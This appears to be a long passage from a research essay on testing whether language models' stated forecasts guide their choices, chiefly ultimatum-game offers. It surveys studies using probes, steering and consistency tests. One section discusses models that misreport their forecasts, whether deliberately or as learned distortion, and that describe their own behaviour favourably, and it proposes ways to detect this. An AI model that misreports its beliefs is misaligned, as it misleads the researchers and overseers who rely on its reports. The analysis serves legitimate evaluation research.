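If rounding and random variation make any single report imprecise, a researcher can collect several and treat each as a noisy measurement of the same belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 16 different prompts for each of 500 cases. They did this in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments.

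Three of the 16 prompts asked how likely something was, in numbers or broad categories. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single numerical degree of belief per case that could account for all 16 answers. A higher degree of belief had to make a "yes" more likely on every prompt. For new cases, they inferred the degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

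This worked well for highly capable models. When two cases had different answers to the same prompt, the accuracy of ordering them by inferred belief was usually 80 to 95 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. The less capable models were much harder to predict.

Smolin and Wilder also checked how much of this predictive success a researcher could get from a single stated probability. Suppose that all the other answers together order 90 percent of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone orders 87 percent. Chance would give 50 percent, so the stated probability recovers 37 of the 40 points above chance, or about 93 percent. The actual share was above 90 percent in the best models and much lower in weak models, where even the full set of answers revealed a less consistent belief.

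However, a correct ordering is not enough for the test of offers, because a researcher finds the best response by multiplying the stated probability by an amount of money. A model that states 80 percent therefore has to choose as if the probability were 80 percent. The fitted belief does not require this, because each prompt can have its own point at which the model switches from "no" to "yes".

Smolin and Wilder examined the probability at which a model switches from one action to another by presenting equivalent decisions in different words. A prompt might say to screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least a third, or that missing a case is twice as bad as an unnecessary test. It might also offer a bet that wins 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. Anyone who maximises the expected result should switch at one third in all of these. Weaker models often accepted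 the bet only at a higher probability. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models shown in detail, switched close to the instructed point whatever the wording.

That is the best evidence so far that a strong model can act on its stated probabilities at face value. But the prompts told the model what to aim for. In the ultimatum game the researcher doesn't, so a proposer that switches offers at an unexpected point may prefer equal splits, or may be acting as if the probability of rejection were higher or lower than the one it stated.

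### Forecasts that change between question and decision

A model's belief may also depend on the reasoning it writes before answering. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. Forecasts also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning.

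This supports the earlier suggestion of asking for the forecast and the offer in two copies of the same conversation, but it may be difficult to choose where to make the copy. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it navigated simple mazes written as text. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In a typical decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and it had almost always settled before the model stated a choice in its text. A model may therefore have settled on an offer before its reasoning mentions one.

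*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports another reason forecasts can shift. The study tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on cases from 20 datasets in areas such as medicine and finance. In one case, a model estimated the probability that a student would drop out. Later, in a fresh context, it received the same facts and was told how bad each mistake would be. It then stated the probability again and decided whether to provide support.

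When the models answered without written reasoning, mentioning costs moved their stated probability that a student would drop out by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after adjusting for random variation, even though it should not change that probability. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Choosing at random between two options would contradict it half the time.

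Written reasoning cut the contradictions to between 5 and 8 percent in three of the larger models, but it did not reliably stop the probabilities from moving. Training the models to keep their original probability and choose accordingly reduced both problems. But a researcher could not use this training before testing a model in the ultimatum game, because the model's offers would no longer be evidence about the original model.

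Okcu and colleagues also found that decisions moved closer to beliefs after reasoning. They define the belief-action gap as the value an agent loses by not taking the best action under its estimated belief. Expected sacrifice is the same calculation with value measured in money. In the mazes, the average gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after the model reasoned. But they had to infer how much the model valued each position from its moves, and predictions based on those values were correct for only 45 percent of new moves, so part of the gap may reflect errors in the estimated values. In three cases that are easier to interpret, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way.

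In the ultimatum game, a 16-point shift would be enough to change the verdict on either the optimist or the pessimist. A researcher can reduce this risk by giving the full rules and payoffs in both prompts and changing only the final question. Comparing forecasts collected alone with those collected alongside an offer would show whether a shift remains.

### Misreported forecasts

A model could pass every test of whether its stated probabilities guide its actions and still not hold those probabilities. Passing means only that some agent with the stated belief would have behaved the same way. Yamin and colleagues say their method cannot rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

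Suppose a proposer can offer only 4 or 5 out of 10, is certain that everyone accepts 5, and cares only about money. It expects 20 percent of responders to reject an offer of 4, which makes that offer worth 4.80 to it, so it offers 5. But the proposer always halves the chance of rejection when a researcher asks for it, so it states 10 percent. On that forecast, an offer of 4 is worth 5.40. The offer of 5 therefore appears to have a surplus of 1 unit and a sacrifice of 0.40, although the proposer gave up nothing.

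The tests for sufficiency and monotonicity do not detect this. Halving a number loses no information, so the false forecast summarises what the proposer knows as well as the true one would. When the proposer reports a higher chance of acceptance, it also believes the chance is higher and is more willing to offer 4. An honest proposer with some liking for equal splits could produce the same data, and because the tests allow any preference, they cannot distinguish the two proposers.

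Yamin and colleagues note that the later stages of training may teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities, so the distortion need not be deliberate. For instance, a model that had learned to speak well of people might understate the chance that they would turn down money out of spite.

Scoring the forecasts against real responders can help, because a proposer whose true forecasts are accurate will look too optimistic if it reports only half the chance of rejection it expects. However, a proposer that honestly reports overly optimistic forecasts would look the same. A more direct check is to tell the model that 80 of the last 100 responders accepted an offer of 4 and all of them accepted 5, and see what it offers. If the model believes these figures, the researcher knows its forecast without having to trust its report. Researchers can also try to decode a model's beliefs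 from its activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt.

### From diagnosis to bargaining

None of these experiments used the ultimatum game, and how well their results apply to it depends on the model. They give reason to doubt that small models act on their stated forecasts. Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which made the generous offers described earlier, are closer in size to the models that contradicted themselves most often than to GPT-5.6 Terra. For such models, a surplus calculated from stated forecasts is weak evidence about motives until a researcher has shown that the forecasts affect the offers.

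The results for strong models are more encouraging, but bargaining differs from diagnosis. The model's decision doesn't change whether a patient has kidney disease, but a responder reacts to the offer, so the proposer needs a forecast for each possible offer. The werewolf transcripts are the closest to bargaining because the model had to judge what another player was hiding, but it did not have to predict how that player would respond to its move. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one number per case is enough may not extend to a whole acceptance curve.

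The chance of disease varies widely among 500 patients, so a model with only a rough sense of who is at risk can order most pairs correctly. The same model could still be too imprecise to choose between offering 4 and 5, because that choice may depend on whether it expects 80 or 90 percent of responders to accept 4.

Diagnosis also has no obvious polite answer, whereas an even split is a familiar social norm. The failure to abstain in Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that a forecast may have little influence when it conflicts with an established habit.

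A researcher could apply Yamin and colleagues' test to bargaining by limiting the model to offers of 4 and 5 and describing many different responders. The model would state each responder's chance of accepting 4 in one context and make its offer in another. Responders who had already answered by the strategy method, as in the Dutch experiment, would supply the true outcomes. If the model offered 5 to every responder even though its forecasts varied, the forecasts would have no visible influence on its offers. The model might not be using them, or its preferences might favor an even split whatever the chance that 4 would be accepted.

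If a description suggests that a responder is poor, a model may offer more to help them, not because it expects a rejection. Its utility would then depend on the description, which the method does not allow. Describing responders by their decisions in earlier games instead of their age or income would reduce this problem, although a model might still reward or punish them for those decisions.

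## How language models use forecasts of other players in games

A proposer has to predict how another player will react and then choose an offer based on that prediction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied these two steps separately in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. These models' weights are public, so the researchers could compare the forecast a model stated with one they decoded from its activations.

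The study used three kinds of games, each with hidden information about the other players. In the repeated matrix games, the model and its opponent each choose action A or B. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability, which the model has to work out from a record of up to 30 earlier rounds. In the poker game, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet on having the highest. In The Chameleon, four players give one-word clues about a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know. The others try to identify the chameleon, who tries to blend in and guess the word.

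The matrix games are the most useful here because the researchers could calculate the best response to any forecast. They also told the model in the prompt that every player, including the model, aimed to maximise its own points, whereas a basic ultimatum game prompt does not specify the proposer's goal.

### Decoding a forecast from activations

Sobotka and colleagues decoded forecasts with *linear probes*, which multiply each of a model's activations by a fixed weight and add up the results. For the matrix games, they recorded 4,000 games and used 65 percent to find the weights that best recovered the opponent's true probabilities. They used another 15 percent to choose the settings and tested the probe on the rest. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose its action, and called the probe's output the model's *internal belief*. To get the *verbal belief*,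 they gave the model the same prompt and asked it directly for its forecast.

Internal beliefs were more accurate than verbal ones in four of five comparisons: the opponent's probabilities, the equilibrium strategies of a matrix game, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. Verbal beliefs were more accurate for the secret word. This may be because the researchers couldn't train a probe for it in the usual way and used a cruder method.

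A probe of this kind finds the most accurate estimate that a simple formula can extract from the activations, whether or not the model uses that estimate. Sobotka and colleagues state that their definition of an internal belief does not assume that the model uses it. They also trained a similar formula on the game record instead of the activations. It predicted the opponent's probabilities nearly as well as the probe did, so the internal belief about those probabilities may be little more than a count of past moves. For the equilibrium strategies, the formula trained on the game record did no better than chance while the probe did well, which suggests that the model had done some computation of its own.

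This limits what a probe could add to the test of offers. If a researcher trained a probe to predict responders' actual decisions and used its output in place of the proposer's acceptance curve, the output would match the true acceptance rates as closely as the activations allowed. A proposer that offered 5 because it overestimated the risk of rejection might then appear to have known that 4 was safe. The researcher would be close to assuming rational expectations again.

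### What acting on the forecast would have earned

Suppose a model forecasts that its opponent will play A 70 percent of the time. If the model plays A, it earns 8 points against A and 2 against B, an average of 6.2. If it plays B, it earns 5 against A and 6 against B, an average of 5.3, so its best response is A. A model that plays A 60 percent of the time earns 5.84 on average, while one that chooses by coin toss earns 5.75. The first model therefore gets only a fifth of the gain over a coin toss that it would get by always playing A.

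Sobotka and colleagues made this calculation for 1,000 matrix games. For all three models, a best response to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama's play covered 34.4 percent of the distance from random choice to optimal play. A player who chose the better action about 67 percent of the time would do equally well, if games are weighted by the points at stake. Best responses to Llama's internal beliefs would have achieved 96.2 percent of the possible improvement over its own play, so it had the information it needed to play better. The researchers found the same pattern with verbal beliefs, which are more relevant here because an acceptance curve consists of them.

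The 95 percent figure makes the models look worse than they were. Sobotka and colleagues compared the best response with the model's probabilities of choosing A and B, so a model that gave the better action a 99 percent chance would still fall slightly short and count among the 95 percent. The 34.4 percent figure is more informative because it measures the size of the shortfall. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated the comparison using only each model's most likely action.

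Some of the shortfall is unrelated to forecasts. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of games drawn this way, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, for instance, the model earns 9.6 or 7.9 points from playing B and only 4.2 or 4.4 from playing A, so it should choose B even with no forecast of the opponent's action. Since the models fell short in about 95 percent of games, they must have fallen short in many where one action was always better.

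A preference for particular letters explains part of this. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 90 percent when it was called A, but usually a much lower one when it was called B. When the researchers changed the order of the two actions, the model still favoured A rather than the action listed first.

### Changing the forecast

To test whether a model's internal beliefs affect its choices, the researchers changed those beliefs directly through *activation steering*. They multiplied a probe's weights by a constant and added the result to the model's activations as it processed the prompt. For example, this might shift Llama's internal belief towards an opponent who usually plays A. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it makes when the opponent actually plays that way.

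In the matrix games, the choices moved in the right direction in about 70 percent of trials, against 50 percent by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in the poker game, the result was close to chance. The result was also close to chance in The Chameleon, but there the researchers had to steer with the cruder method, which had already decoded the secret word poorly. The internal belief therefore seems to have a weak influence in the matrix games. Alternatively, the models may choose their actions from a richer representation of the opponent that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

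The researchers also wrote the internal belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices a good deal and reduced the preference for the letter A, but it did not reliably raise payoffs. The result is relevant to whether a researcher should ask for forecasts before or after offers. If a model offers 5 when asked only for an offer and 3 after stating its forecasts, the forecasts have affected its offer, but the model hasn't necessarily used them well. If its forecasts match the optimist's in the earlier example, the best response is 4 rather than 3.

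Models can also choose well without a belief that researchers can decode. In another version of the matrix games, the opponent was one of two types, and the model had to infer which. The researchers varied how many steps this inference took. Their probes were worst at identifying the type in the version with the most steps, where the two types differed only in their payoffs. Yet in that version Llama chose the best response 94 percent of the time and Qwen 86 percent, more often than in the versions with fewer steps. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have used the game record and the payoffs to choose without working out the type. An ultimatum offer that equals the best response could likewise come from a rule of thumb that happens to fit the forecasts.

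### Models that reason before choosing

Sobotka and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat the parts of the study that don't require access to activations. GPT-5 and Claude, which could write out their reasoning before answering, stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test and mostly lost the preference for particular letters. Claude's written reasoning often included a forecast of the opponent's behaviour, so its belief was already in the text when it chose.

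The researchers reported payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning. If the model had chosen the best response to its stated belief, it would have earned more in 8.5 percent of trials in games with two actions and 28.1 percent in games with three. It may have departed from its stated beliefs more often than this, because the figures leave out trials in which the belief was wrong and following it would have lost points.

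An ultimatum game with 10 units and whole-unit offers has 11 possible actions. If adding a third action more than triples the number of departures from the best response that lower a model's payoff, the model may do considerably worse with 11. But offers have a natural order, and adjacent offers often earn nearly the same amount, so a mistake may also lose less. The matrix games do not show which effect is larger. They also do not show how well GPT-5 and Claude would do, since there is no payoff comparison for either.

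### Forecasts in a trust game

In the trust game, a sender receives $10 and chooses how much of it to send to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the receiver decides how much to return. A selfish sender should send money only if she expects to get back more than she sends, so her best choice depends on her forecast of the receiver's response, just as a selfish proposer's best offer depends on the proposer's acceptance curve.

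In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had models play the sender to test whether a model playing a role acts as it predicts such people will act. Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 received descriptions of 50 invented people, including details such as age, education and personality. Each model predicted how a trait would affect the amount people send, then played the game as each of the 50 people. The researchers did not ask the models to predict how much the receiver would return.

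The researchers asked for the prediction in three ways. The table gives the typical correlation between the predicted ranking and the ranking in actual play, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

| Question to the model | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank groups by how trusting they are, without the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Rank groups by how trusting they are, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
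| Estimate the dollars each group sends, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game did not make the models' predictions more consistent with their behaviour. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that asking for dollar amounts gave more accurate rankings, but the table clearly supports this only for Gemma. The wording of the question could also reverse a prediction. Llama 3.1 70B ranked age groups by trust in exactly the opposite order to its later play when it didn't know the rules, but got the order exactly right when it estimated dollar amounts. The correlations behind these comparisons are rough because some traits have very few categories. US citizenship has only two, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1.

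A model could rank effects correctly and still badly misjudge their size. All three models correctly predicted the order in which openness to experience would affect sending. But when asked for dollar amounts, they overstated by about 55 percentage points the share of the variation that openness explained. A proposer with the same fault might correctly predict that responders accept 5 more often than 4 but exaggerate the difference. If the true chances of acceptance were 98 and 90 percent, and the proposer forecast 98 and 70 percent, its best response would appear to be 5 when it was actually 4.

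In another experiment, the researchers added a prediction to the prompt before the model played. Adding the model's own prediction raised the correlation between prediction and behaviour from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma. When the researchers supplied a slightly altered prediction, its correlation with behaviour was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 70B, −0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 for Gemma. These correlations were all lower than those for the models' own predictions when the prompt contained no prediction. A larger alteration did not always lower the correlation further, which suggests that some of the variation is noise.

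A researcher could tell a model acting as proposer how often responders have accepted each offer, and so know its forecast without asking. The model might ignore the figures, however, as these models partly ignored the predictions they received. It may be more likely to use a record of past decisions than a claim about which sorts of people are generous, but the researcher would have to check that its offers change when the figures do.

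The study also had models predict their own actions over six rounds with a receiver who always returned $1, $3 or $5, or everything the receiver had if that was less. The predictions mostly became less accurate for later rounds. This design could also have tested best responses, because the receiver's behaviour was fixed. Against a receiver who returns $5, a selfish sender limited to whole dollars does best by sending $2, which becomes $6 and brings back $5. But the researchers measured only whether the model sent what it had predicted.

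### Ultimatum proposers with assigned beliefs

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, studied agents with different "beliefs" in the ultimatum game. These beliefs are dispositions that the prompt assigns, such as being greedy, fair or selfless, and they include no forecast of what the responder will accept.

The researchers ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. In each round, the proposer made an offer and chose a label for its strategy, from "very greedily" to "very generously". The labels usually matched the disposition assigned to the agent. According to figures the researchers corrected in October 2026, fair agents labelled their opening proposal as fair in 848 of 900 games, greedy agents chose a greedy label in 896 of 899, and selfless agents chose a generous one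 in 740 of 899.

These counts cover the labels, not the amounts of money. Greedy proposers settled for 60 to 64 percent of the sum on average, although the researchers had expected a greedy person to demand at least 70 percent. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training for cooperation made the models less greedy than they were instructed to be. But these percentages are the shares the players finally agreed on, so resistance from responders could also have lowered them.

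Some proposers had to reason about the responder's beliefs, desires and intentions before making an offer. This reasoning is the closest the study comes to a forecast of rejection, but the agents expressed it in words, without probabilities. It initially appeared to bring opening offers closer to human norms, but most of the effects of the reasoning methods disappeared when the researchers accounted for dependence between the simulated games.

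The rules also differed from the standard game's. After a rejection, the players could try again for up to five rounds, and they got nothing only if they never agreed, so the proposer lost much less from an early rejection. Suppose the optimist from the earlier example expects to earn 4.90 units in later rounds if the responder rejects her first offer. If her forecasts for that first offer stay the same, opening with 4 is worth 0.90 × 6 + 0.10 × 4.90, or 5.89 units, and opening with 3 is worth 0.70 × 7 + 0.30 × 4.90, or 6.37. Her best opening offer falls from 4 to 3, so a researcher who used the single-round calculation would miss part of her surplus.

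### The closest thing to a direct test

No confirmed experiment pairs a language model's ultimatum offers with its own full acceptance curve. Araujo and Uhlig's *How does AI Distribute the pie?* comes closest. They had a range of models play both roles, varying the sum of money and whether the other player was a human or an AI. Some models made seemingly altruistic offers, which an earlier version of the paper describes as offers of more than half. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that these offers reflect the risk of rejection.

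*How does AI distribute the pie?*, a research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute on the same work, says that models often "leave money on the table" because responders would have accepted less. The two claims are compatible if the models overestimate the risk of rejection.

A single forecast would do much to test this explanation. With 10 units to divide, a selfish proposer should offer 6 only if it expects at least a fifth of responders to reject an even split. That forecast would be very pessimistic, given how readily people accept even splits. If a model offers 6 but also states a 95 percent chance that the responder would accept 5, the risk of rejection cannot explain its offer by its own forecast, even if its reasoning mentions that risk.

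Other evidence suggests that the risk of rejection affects some models' offers but not others'. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) compared ten leading models and found that only five offered more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer, than in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot. Four of the ten were consistently more generous than human proposers and two were consistently less generous. For the other four, the comparison with humans depended on the size of the sum.

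A direct test would therefore probably find surpluses in only some models. The five models that offered no more when responders could reject are good candidates, especially if they give away much of the sum in both games and expect responders to accept less. But even a model that values equality would have no surplus if it expected responders to reject anything below half.

### A baseline without fairness

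A model that often misses its best response when fairness is irrelevant will sometimes miss it in the ultimatum game too. Researchers need to know how often this happens before treating surplus offers as evidence of anything other than mistakes. Studies of human players need the same baseline, since people failed to best respond in a third to almost half of their choices in the matrix games described earlier.

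Suppose a model makes 20 ultimatum offers and 8 of them exceed the best response to its own forecasts. If the model makes errors of that kind 8.5 percent of the time in comparable games without a fairness motive, error alone would produce 8 or more such offers in less than one in 5,000 experiments. If the error rate is 28.1 percent, it would do so in about 17 percent of them. These are GPT-5.4 mini's error rates in games with two and three actions, respectively, so even a small change in the baseline game can determine whether error is a plausible explanation for the high offers.

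Error rates from matrix games are a poor substitute for a purpose-built baseline. A wrong choice between A and B is neither generous nor mean, so it can't show whether a model would offer too much or too little. The prompts in Sobotka and colleagues' study also stated what the opponent would earn from each outcome, so a model could have weighed the opponent's payoff despite being told to maximise its own points. The researchers raised the possibility that later training makes models less focused on their own payoffs, but they tested versions of Qwen without that training only for the accuracy of their beliefs.

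A better baseline keeps the numbers of the ultimatum game but removes the other player. The researcher tells the model that it has 10 units and can pay some of them to open a locked box. The model keeps the rest if the box opens and gets nothing if it stays locked. Suppose each payment has the same chance of opening the box as the optimist gives responders of accepting that offer. The best payment is then 4, as in the ultimatum game, but a model that pays 5 can't be doing so out of fairness, because nobody receives the payment.

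Suppose the model plays both games 100 times with these probabilities. It pays 5 to open the box in 40 runs, 4 in another 40 and 3 in the remaining 20, so its average surplus is (40 − 20)/100, or 0.20 units. In the ultimatum game, it offers 5 in 70 runs, 4 in 25 and 3 in 5, for an average surplus of 0.65 units. The difference of 0.45 units is the part of the surplus that depends on having a responder. Counting only the 70 surplus offers would overstate the evidence for fairness, because the model also paid a surplus in 40 of the box runs, where there was no one to be fair to.

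The researcher can also use the box to help estimate λ, the amount of noise in the logit rule, without assuming anything about the model's attitude to other people. The researcher can then compare the model's offers with those the rule predicts for a proposer who wants only money.

A model that receives the probabilities in the prompt only has to choose well, whereas an ultimatum proposer must also make a forecast and use it to choose an offer. To include both steps, a second version of the box can replace the probabilities with a record of earlier attempts at each payment. The researcher asks for the model's forecast in one conversation and its payment in another, then calculates the best response from the forecast. If the model chooses well when it receives the probabilities but badly when it has to infer them, it has trouble using its own forecasts.

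The researcher could also keep the responder and instruct the model to care only about its own money. Its offers should then match the best response, except for error. However, the greedy proposers in Yadav and colleagues' study settled for less than the researchers expected, so a model may not fully adopt a selfish role. Any remaining surplus could come from error or from concern for the other player, so the box is easier to interpret.

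Each model needs its own baseline. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* includes an auction in which the winner does not pay its own bid. Under the rules, each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, whatever the others do, so it needs no forecast or sense of fairness. One of the two models tested bid its true value in all 30 trials, and the other did so in only 3.3 percent of them. But the second model's bids were usually close to the true value, and the item still went to the bidder who valued it most in every auction. Its failure rate of almost 97 percent is therefore a poor measure of how much its mistakes cost. A baseline for the ultimatum game should likewise report the expected sacrifice along with the number of errors.

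## What else could explain an offer above the best response

A model can offer more than its best response for reasons unrelated to fairness, including simple mistakes. The optimist from the earlier example illustrates most of the other reasons. Her forecasts make 4 units out of 10 the best response, with expected earnings of 5.40 units, but she offers 5, which lowers her expected earnings to 4.90. Several motives could lead her to give up the 0.50 units, and a researcher can often tell them apart by changing one feature of the game.

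### Risk aversion

The optimist forecasts a 90 percent chance of keeping 6 units if she offers 4, and a 98 percent chance of keeping 5 if she offers 5. The lower offer earns more on average, but it is five times as likely to leave her with nothing. A proposer who dislikes risk may prefer to offer 5 even if she doesn't care about the responder.

Economists often describe risk aversion by assuming that x units of money have a utility of x^a. If a is 1, only the average amount matters. The further a falls below 1, the more money a person will give up for safety. The optimist prefers to offer 5 if

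0.98 × 5^a > 0.90 × 6^a

which is true when a is below about 0.47. A person with an a of 0.47 would swap an even chance of winning 10 units for a certain 2.3.

Many people are about this cautious. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games*, gave 634 Chinese students ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. A student who cared only about the average payoff would have picked the safer lottery four times. More than half picked it at least six times, which the researchers considered serious risk aversion.

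Language models may be less cautious when they know the odds. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with stated odds. When the model reasoned before answering, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value, and its estimated a was close to 1. But when the prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled. A prompt that describes an angry or threatening responder might therefore raise a model's offer by making it more cautious.

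The same model strongly preferred a gamble with known 50 percent odds to one with unknown odds, a pattern economists call *ambiguity aversion*. An ultimatum proposer normally has to guess the odds of rejection, and the response to an even split is usually the easiest to guess. A model could therefore offer 5 because its forecast for an offer of 4 is uncertain, even if it would take the gamble at known odds.

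The locked box described earlier can reveal risk aversion, because it has the same odds as the ultimatum game but nobody receives the payment. A risk-averse optimist who offers 5 in the game also pays 5 to open the box. To detect ambiguity aversion, the researcher has to leave out the odds and let the model estimate them from a record of past attempts.

With human proposers, a researcher can also keep the responder and pay both players in chances to win a fixed prize, as in the binarized scoring rule for forecasts. If each unit is worth a 10 percent chance of the prize, an offer of 4 gives the optimist a 54 percent chance of winning overall, and an offer of 5 gives her 49 percent. She should prefer the higher chance of the same prize however much she dislikes risk, so if she still offers 5, she has a reason other than risk aversion.

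### Dislike of inequality

Inequity aversion is a form of intrinsic fairness, so it is one of the explanations the test is meant to find. It doesn't have to be strong to produce a surplus. Suppose the optimist loses β units of utility for every unit she is ahead of the responder. An accepted offer of 4 puts her 2 units ahead, so the offer's expected utility is 0.90 × (6 − 2β). The even split is still worth 4.90, and she prefers it when β is above 0.28.

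Researchers often look for intrinsic fairness in the dictator game, but such a mild dislike of inequality would not show up there, because a dictator gives money away only if β is above 0.5. Reducing inequality costs less money in the ultimatum game because a higher offer also makes rejection less likely. Raising her offer from 4 to 5 costs the optimist 0.50 units of expected money and removes an expected gap of 1.80 units, which is about 0.28 units of money per unit of inequality.

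With a β of 0.4, the optimist would therefore offer 5 in the ultimatum game and keep all 10 units as a dictator. These choices are consistent, so a researcher would be wrong to take the dictator choice as proof that her ultimatum offer was purely strategic.

The same can happen if she values the responder's money rather than equality. Suppose each unit the responder receives is worth w units to her. She prefers offering 5 to offering 4 if w is above about 0.38, but she gives nothing as a dictator unless w is above 1.

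Two weak motives can also combine to raise an offer. If the optimist has an a of 0.7, risk aversion alone will not make her offer 5, and neither will a β of 0.2. The two together will make her offer 5 if her risk aversion applies to what she earns after the deduction for inequality. A researcher who assumed she was indifferent to risk would conclude that her β was at least 0.28. Measuring her risk aversion with the box first would prevent this mistake.

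### Learned answers

The ultimatum game appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may offer half simply because that is the usual answer in its training text. Its forecasts could come from the same literature, for instance from published acceptance rates. The offer and the forecasts might then both be realistic even though neither influenced the other.

Zhang and colleagues point out that if a model's altruism only reflects its training data, small changes in wording or incentives might break it. In their dictator game, Llama-3.1-8B gave away 49.1 percent of the money when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1 percent when the prompt described it as selfish. So one word can change its behaviour a great deal, but a model that follows instructions should respond to such a word whatever the source of its usual answer.

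A better test changes the game so that the familiar answer, offering half the units, no longer gives equal payoffs. Suppose the proposer has 12 units, each worth $1 to the proposer and $3 to the responder. An offer of 3 units gives both players $9, while an offer of 6 gives the proposer $6 and the responder $18. Inequality aversion would favor an offer of about 3, whereas repeating the familiar answer would mean offering 6. The researcher also has to ask for new forecasts, since responders may accept far fewer units when each is worth more to them.

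### Moral rules

A proposer may also follow a rule about how people should act, without valuing the responder's payoff or equality. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) studies a rule based on the question "What if others acted like me?" In its theory, each person chooses an offer and a *rejection threshold*, the smallest offer they would accept, before learning which role they will have. Each person puts weight κ (kappa) on what they would earn if the other player used the same strategy, and weight 1 − κ on what they expect to earn from the actual player. The theory also includes a dislike of earning less or more than the other player.

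Suppose the optimist would reject anything below 5 as a responder. If everyone used her strategy and she offered 4, everyone would reject it and she would earn nothing in either role. If she offered 5, she would earn 5 in either role. Since she has only an even chance of being the proposer, raising her offer from 4 to 5 lowers her actual expected earnings by 0.25 units. If she keeps her threshold at 5 and has no other concern about her offer, she offers 5 when

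5κ > 0.25 × (1 − κ)

which is true when κ is above about 0.05. A small moral concern is therefore enough to produce a surplus.

The rule does not always require an even split. If the optimist were willing to accept 4 as a responder, the rule would also allow her to offer 4. If everyone acted like her, she would keep 6 as a proposer and receive 4 as a responder, which again averages 5. The rule favours the even split over other acceptable offers only if extra money matters less to her the more she has.

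In this theory, people reject positive offers only if they dislike having less than the other player, a dislike Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe call spite. When spite is small, a stronger moral concern raises both the offer and the rejection threshold. A researcher can test for this by asking the model, in a separate context, for the smallest offer it would accept. If prompts that raise this threshold also raise the model's offers, the model may be following such a rule, although the prompts could also have changed its forecasts.

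The researcher can also change how the roles are assigned. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite an experiment in which people behaved more prosocially when the experimenters emphasised that either player could end up in either role. A proposer who imagines the roles reversed might therefore offer less if the prompt says they could never be reversed. Dislike of inequality gives a proposer no reason to react to this change.

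### Mistakes at the edge of the range

The box measures how often a model makes mistakes, but the effect of those mistakes depends on the best response. With a best response of 4, a model can err in either direction, and its mistakes may roughly cancel out. If responders accept almost anything, the best response is close to zero and nearly every mistake is too high an offer, so even a completely selfish model would have a positive average surplus. The comparison box should therefore have the same best payment as the game, with the same odds on either side of it.

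### When the offer shapes the forecast

The test assumes that the forecast influences the offer, but a proposer may also adjust her forecast to fit her offer. After offering 5, she may justify her choice by lowering her estimate of the chance that 4 would be accepted, which can hide a surplus.

A proposer can create a surplus by changing the forecast in the opposite direction. Suppose the pessimist offers 5 because he thinks an offer of 4 has only a 75 percent chance of acceptance. Afterwards he would rather think of himself as generous than as afraid, so he tells the researcher that 90 percent of responders would have accepted 4. On that forecast, his offer is 1 unit above the best response. A model might do the same if its training taught it to describe its own behaviour favourably.

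Forecasts can also reflect what the forecaster would do as a responder. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe note that Candelo and colleagues found a positive correlation between people's offers and the thresholds they would set as responders. Candelo and colleagues attributed it to the *false consensus effect*, the tendency to overestimate how much other people are like oneself. A fair-minded proposer who would reject 4 may therefore forecast that many others would too. Her offer of 5 will then look like a best response, even if she would have offered 5 regardless of her forecast.

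A lenient responder can show the opposite pattern. Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive amount. If it had based its forecasts on its own behaviour as a responder but offered half because that was the familiar answer, its offer would have appeared to have a surplus of about 4 units out of 10.

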